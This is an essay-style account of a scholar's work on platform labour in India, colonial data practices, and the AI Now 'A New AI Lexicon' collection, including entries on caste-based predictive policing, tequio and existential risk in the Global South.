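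Indian law has since moved towards protecting gig and platform workers without making them employees. The Code on Social Security, which Parliament passed in 2020 and the government brought into force in November 2025, recognises them as a group outside the usual employment relationship. It requires platform companies to pay 1–2% of their annual turnover into a fund for benefits such as accident and health cover, but it does not guarantee the workers a minimum wage.

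Karnataka, the state that includes Bengaluru, passed its own law in 2025. Companies there must pay a welfare fee on each transaction, write contracts in simple language and give workers notice before changing their terms. Under a similar notice rule in Noida, the couriers would have heard about the pay cut before it took effect, though the company could still have made it.

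## Essays and editing on AI outside the West

### From apps to AI

Raval came to artificial intelligence through the apps she already studied. In 2019 she wrote *Automating informality* for that year's Global Information Society Watch, a collection of reports on AI, human rights and development. At the time, most research on AI and jobs followed a 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that about 47% of US jobs were open to automation. Raval thought this was a poor starting point for India, where informal work makes up more than 80% of non-farm employment and finding jobs for young people is a bigger political worry than an ageing workforce.

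Raval expected that, at least in the near future, software would rearrange work between people and machines more than it would replace people. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi call this "heteromation". (Raval had been a teaching assistant for Nardi at Irvine.) She argued that apps let some people into work that caste, religion or a lack of contacts had closed to them, but would probably entrench insecurity unless governments designed AI policy around informal workers.

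On the hopeful side, Raval pointed out that migrants used to need references and proof of residence to find work in a city, and that apps let them bypass the people who asked for these. Lalvani's findings on proof of residence in Mumbai show that this is only partly right. But Raval also described companies tracking workers' movements, rest and even what they did while logged off. She thought it no coincidence that companies tested and refined such tools on informal workers, whose conditions few people monitor. Tracking also reassures middle-class customers, some of whom already regard certain castes and religious groups as suspect.

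Nearly all of this evidence comes from platform work, much of it from studies by Raval and her colleagues. She acknowledged that "artificial intelligence" covers many technologies and limited the report to algorithmic platforms. It is therefore decent evidence about dispatch and rating software in India but weak evidence about AI in offices, hospitals or courts. A reader at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute credited Raval with discussing India separately rather than treating the Global South as one place, as others do. However, she still generalizes from India to the whole Global South in her conclusions.

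The report is briefest on the labour that goes into AI itself. Workers in poorer countries clean data, label images and moderate posts for low pay, and some products sold as AI assistants turned out to rely on human workers. Raval warned that some of these workers have no clear idea what the data is for and may be unknowingly helping to build police surveillance. She drew mainly on press reports for this part.

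Raval returned to the subject of hidden workers in *Interrupting Invisibility in a Global World* (2021), an essay for the magazine *Interactions*. By then researchers were using "invisible labour" for work ranging from online piecework to food delivery. Raval drew on her research in South Asia to ask whose labour a global technology industry hides. The question is useful because the term covers workers who are hidden in different ways. Customers may never think about a courier's unpaid waiting, but a courier in a company T-shirt is all too visible to the police. Most people who use an AI product will never meet anyone who labelled its data.

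### Counting people

Data workers also appear at the end of *An Agenda for Decolonizing Data Science* (2019), where Raval urged historians to help organise them. The essay, which her CV dates to 2020, was a reply to the historian Manan Asif. Asif had compared big data with area studies, the research on foreign regions that American public and private funders supported after the Second World War. Asif saw both as attempts by the United States to know the world in order to manage it, and wanted historians of colonialism to take part wherever people make decisions about automation.

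Raval agreed and traced the history further back. Her main example was fingerprinting in British India, which she knew from Chandak Sengoopta's book *Imprint of the Raj*. Routinely identifying civilians would have been unthinkable in Britain, but colonial officials thought it urgent after the uprising of 1857. Administrators such as Herbert Hope Risley also compiled censuses and handbooks that sorted people by caste, tribe and occupation, with sample photographs. Raval compared these records with modern risk-assessment models. In both cases, she argued, officials want to know what threat a person might pose and have little interest in the rest of that person's life.

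She concluded that violent uses are not incidental to data science, and doubted that simply repurposing its tools would put them to better use. The history alone isn't enough to support that conclusion. It shows what officials wanted from fingerprints in the nineteenth century, but whether a tool still serves the same purpose depends on who runs it now and under what rules.

Her argument about databases is harder to accept. Following the theorist Mark Poster, Raval wrote that a database breaks a person into separate fields, which anyone with access can recombine for whatever purpose they have at the time. Because the records were never meant to represent a person faithfully, she called it "somewhat futile" to demand accuracy, or to hold someone accountable after a decision. But a person whom the police wrongly list as an offender has good reason to want the entry corrected, whatever the database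 is for. Raval preferred refusal, and cited the campaign to "abolish big data".

Her paper on gender data, "To be Counted When They Count You", applied similar doubts to people who collect data in order to help. The Centre for Internet & Society in Bangalore and Canada's International Development Research Centre commissioned it, and her CV dates it to 2021. In 2015 the United Nations adopted its Sustainable Development Goals, one of which is gender equality, and described data as the "lifeblood of decision-making". Projects such as Data2X then set out to close gaps in the statistics on women. Raval asked who was setting this agenda and how it dealt with the often incomplete records in the Global South. She argued that the "gender data revolution" mostly meant counting women in poorer countries, often without letting them help decide what to count. A government can more easily ignore a problem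 that nobody has counted, so her argument is much stronger as a demand that the women take part than as a reason not to collect the data.

### A New AI Lexicon

Raval's largest project on AI was editing *A New AI Lexicon*, a collection of short essays. She and Amba Kak wrote the call for contributions, which the AI Now Institute published in January 2021. They named the project after Raymond Williams's *Keywords*, a book on the changing meanings of words such as "culture", and Maya Ganesh's online dictionary *A is for Another*. Each contributor would write 1,000 to 1,500 words about one term, old or new, from the debate about AI. The editors gave preference to entries about marginalised communities and offered to pay a limited number of writers.

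Kak came to the project from technology policy. According to her AI Now Institute staff biography, *Amba Kak*, she had advised India's telecommunications regulator on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and had worked on global policy at Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser. She later advised the US Federal Trade Commission on AI and is now co-executive director of AI Now. She still held that post in August 2026, when she called for rules on Meta's business model in a Democracy Now! interview about the company's legal settlement with US states.

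Raval and Kak addressed the call to critical AI researchers, who study the social and political effects of AI systems and who holds power over them. They approved of the field's shift in focus from biased models to the institutions and histories around them. But they argued that most of this research comes from the global North and that its researchers take American and European laws and infrastructure as their baseline, often without noticing. For instance, a proposal that a regulator should audit an algorithm assumes there is a regulator with the staff and legal power to do it.

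They also thought the field defined AI too narrowly. Researchers who take AI to mean machine learning and similar predictive software start their history with the software and miss the paper registers, censuses and caste lists from which officials built the databases.

From this, Raval and Kak concluded that "fairness", "transparency" and "accountability" may not mean the same thing everywhere, and may not mean much in some places. They pointed to laws still shaped by colonial rule, unreliable records, and governments that depend on foreign companies and keep starting and abandoning data projects. These facts show that fairness is harder to check in such places, but showing that people there mean something different by the word would take evidence about how they use it.

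Raval and Kak (2021) reported in *Launching 'A New AI Lexicon'* that the project drew over 130 pitches, more than they had expected, and that they had selected over 40 essays. The first two appeared in June 2021. Hannah Zeavin, writing on care, argued that platforms offering it also collect data to predict and control people. Anna and Kelly Pendergrast, writing on maintenance, argued that anyone who brings an AI system into the world takes on a duty to look after it. Later entries covered consent, monopolization and "algolinguicism", and the last is dated 16 December 2021 in AI Now's list of guest posts.

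The total of 45 in Raval's CV is compatible with AI Now's online index, *Collection*, which has three pages and lists 18 titles on the first. But the index omits the entry on caste, so it can't confirm the total.

### Caste and tequio

That entry is the clearest example of what the editors meant by older systems of classification. In *AI-based policing*, Sonavane and Bej traced how a colonial label might end up in a crime-prediction model. In 1871 the Criminal Tribes Act declared whole communities, many of them nomadic, criminals by birth. India repealed the Act in 1952, and the communities now call themselves Vimukta, or "freed". Several states then passed laws on "habitual offenders", and police stations still keep registers of such people, with details of their relatives, property, habits and movements. The category does not mention caste, but in some cities most of the people the police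 put in it are Vimukta.

The police are now uploading these registers to a national database, which could supply the data for predictive policing. Deleting the caste column would not help much, because a person's address, ancestry and occupation are all clues to caste. The records also underrepresent offenders from dominant castes. Sonavane and Bej, both lawyers, described cases in which police refused to register complaints by Dalit families or played down the crimes against them.

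In two of their cases, the attackers belonged to locally dominant groups that were not upper-caste. This complicates the usual comparison between caste and race, since a simple division into oppressors and oppressed would have misled anyone checking the data. It also supports Raval and Kak's point that a concept built around race in the United States may need reworking for India.

Sonavane and Bej were mostly forecasting. They described data that a predictive system could use and explained why the system would probably discriminate, but they did not test a working one. They also wrote that nobody has documented how far the police single out Vimukta communities, so although the mechanism they describe is convincing, the size of its effect is unknown.

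Other contributors introduced words that English-language debates lack. In *Tequiologies*, Sánchez Benítez used a term that the Mixe linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar coined in Mexico. *Tequio*, from a Nahuatl word for work or duty, is labour that people owe to their community, and a tequiology is roughly a technology that people make together for mutual support. Sánchez Benítez grew up in a Mexican farming village where the school taught that technology meant computers and aeroplanes. Outside school, farmers met to work out how best to build an irrigation system, then built it.

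In such villages an assembly usually makes the big decisions, and gives supporters and opponents equal time to speak. Sánchez Benítez wanted AI projects to go through a similar process. Companies and the Mexican government were promoting AI for agriculture, and in the essay Sánchez Benítez asked whether farmers needed it at all or were being treated as a new market for a technical fix to climate change. The new word matters because an assembly can reject a crop-prediction model, whereas someone who asks whether the model is fair has usually accepted that there will be one.

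Training a large AI model costs too much for a village to do on its own, unlike digging irrigation channels. Sánchez Benítez partly acknowledged this by noting how much computing power AI requires. The nearest example in the essay, AmericasNLP, is promising but isn't run by a village assembly. It encourages machine translation for Indigenous languages and gives native speakers a central role.

### The entry on existential risk

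The Lexicon also has an entry on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. In that entry, *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Singh and Vale argued that the usual discussion of superintelligent machines centres on the North. They claimed that people in the Global South already face dangers from AI of equal size and moral weight. Drawing on research by Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues, they argued that whether a risk is existential depends on people's exposure and vulnerability as well as on the hazard itself.

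Singh and Vale gave military, economic and environmental examples. A UN panel had reported the use of autonomous weapons in Libya, and chatbots threatened call-centre jobs in countries such as the Philippines. Press reports in 2021 put the use of bots in the call-centre industry at almost 25%, up from less than 10% before the pandemic. Mining for AI hardware and dumping electronic waste also do most of their damage in poorer countries. Singh and Vale then discussed what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a dismal and irreparable form. They thought a future with safe superintelligence, ruined ecosystems and widespread misery in the South should count as an example.

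These are serious harms, and Singh and Vale were right that a shock a rich country absorbs can be fatal in a poor one. But losing call-centre jobs, however badly it hurts a region, is a different kind of event from extinction, and they did not show that the two are equally serious. People can be concerned about both, since an AI system that nobody could control would also endanger people in the Global South, who have had little say in building it. Singh and Vale called such scenarios "far-off" in 2021, but that is harder to assume now.

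This was Singh and Vale's position, and publishing it did not commit the editors to it. Raval's CV to July 2023 lists nothing on AI safety or catastrophic risk. AI Now still distrusts talk of extinction. On its *Press* page for November 2026, it credits its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, with separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". Raval had left the institute four years earlier, so this is not evidence of her view.

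### Does fairness need a shared meaning?

Raval's essays and the Lexicon entries argue from cases rather than measurements. Cases can show that something can happen, such as a colonial category surviving in a modern database, but they are much weaker evidence that critical AI research as a whole is centred on the West. Raval and Kak asserted this without counting, for example, where authors at the field's main conferences work or which countries they study. The claim may well be true, but the over 40 essays that agree with it are not independent evidence, because the editors chose them from responses to a call that already stated the conclusion. Raval's preference for cases also shows in *Data Justice Stories* (2022), a repository of case studies written with David Leslie, the first author, and eight others.

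Critics can also object that AI needs shared standards of fairness. Companies sell the same systems in many countries, and if each country sets its own definition of fairness, a company can point to the weakest one. A government accused of discrimination can reply that foreigners don't understand its culture. The entry on caste seems to support these critics. Sonavane and Bej ended it by asking whether predictive policing should exist when it cannot embody fairness and "our fundamental principles of justice". Their complaint is persuasive because readers in any country can see why it is wrong to treat people as criminals by birth.

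Raval and Kak could reply that they asked how words such as fairness should be "redefined or even retooled" and did not propose dropping them. A rule against penalising people for their birth can apply everywhere, even though the groups it must protect vary from place to place. An auditor who checked an Indian policing system only for race and gender bias could approve it without considering caste. This position is more moderate than the one in Raval's essay on data science, where she doubted that repurposed tools would be enough, though she was discussing the technology there rather than the vocabulary.

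The reply runs into a data problem, because an auditor can't find out whether a system treats Vimukta people unfairly without knowing who they are. India has no official count of them, and the state spreads them across several other caste categories. Someone would have to start recording them separately, and the last government to do that thoroughly also called them criminals. Raval's paper on gender data suggests a partial answer, which is to let the people being counted help decide what is recorded. Vimukta groups have asked for official recognition, but they would still have to trust the state with a list of who they are.
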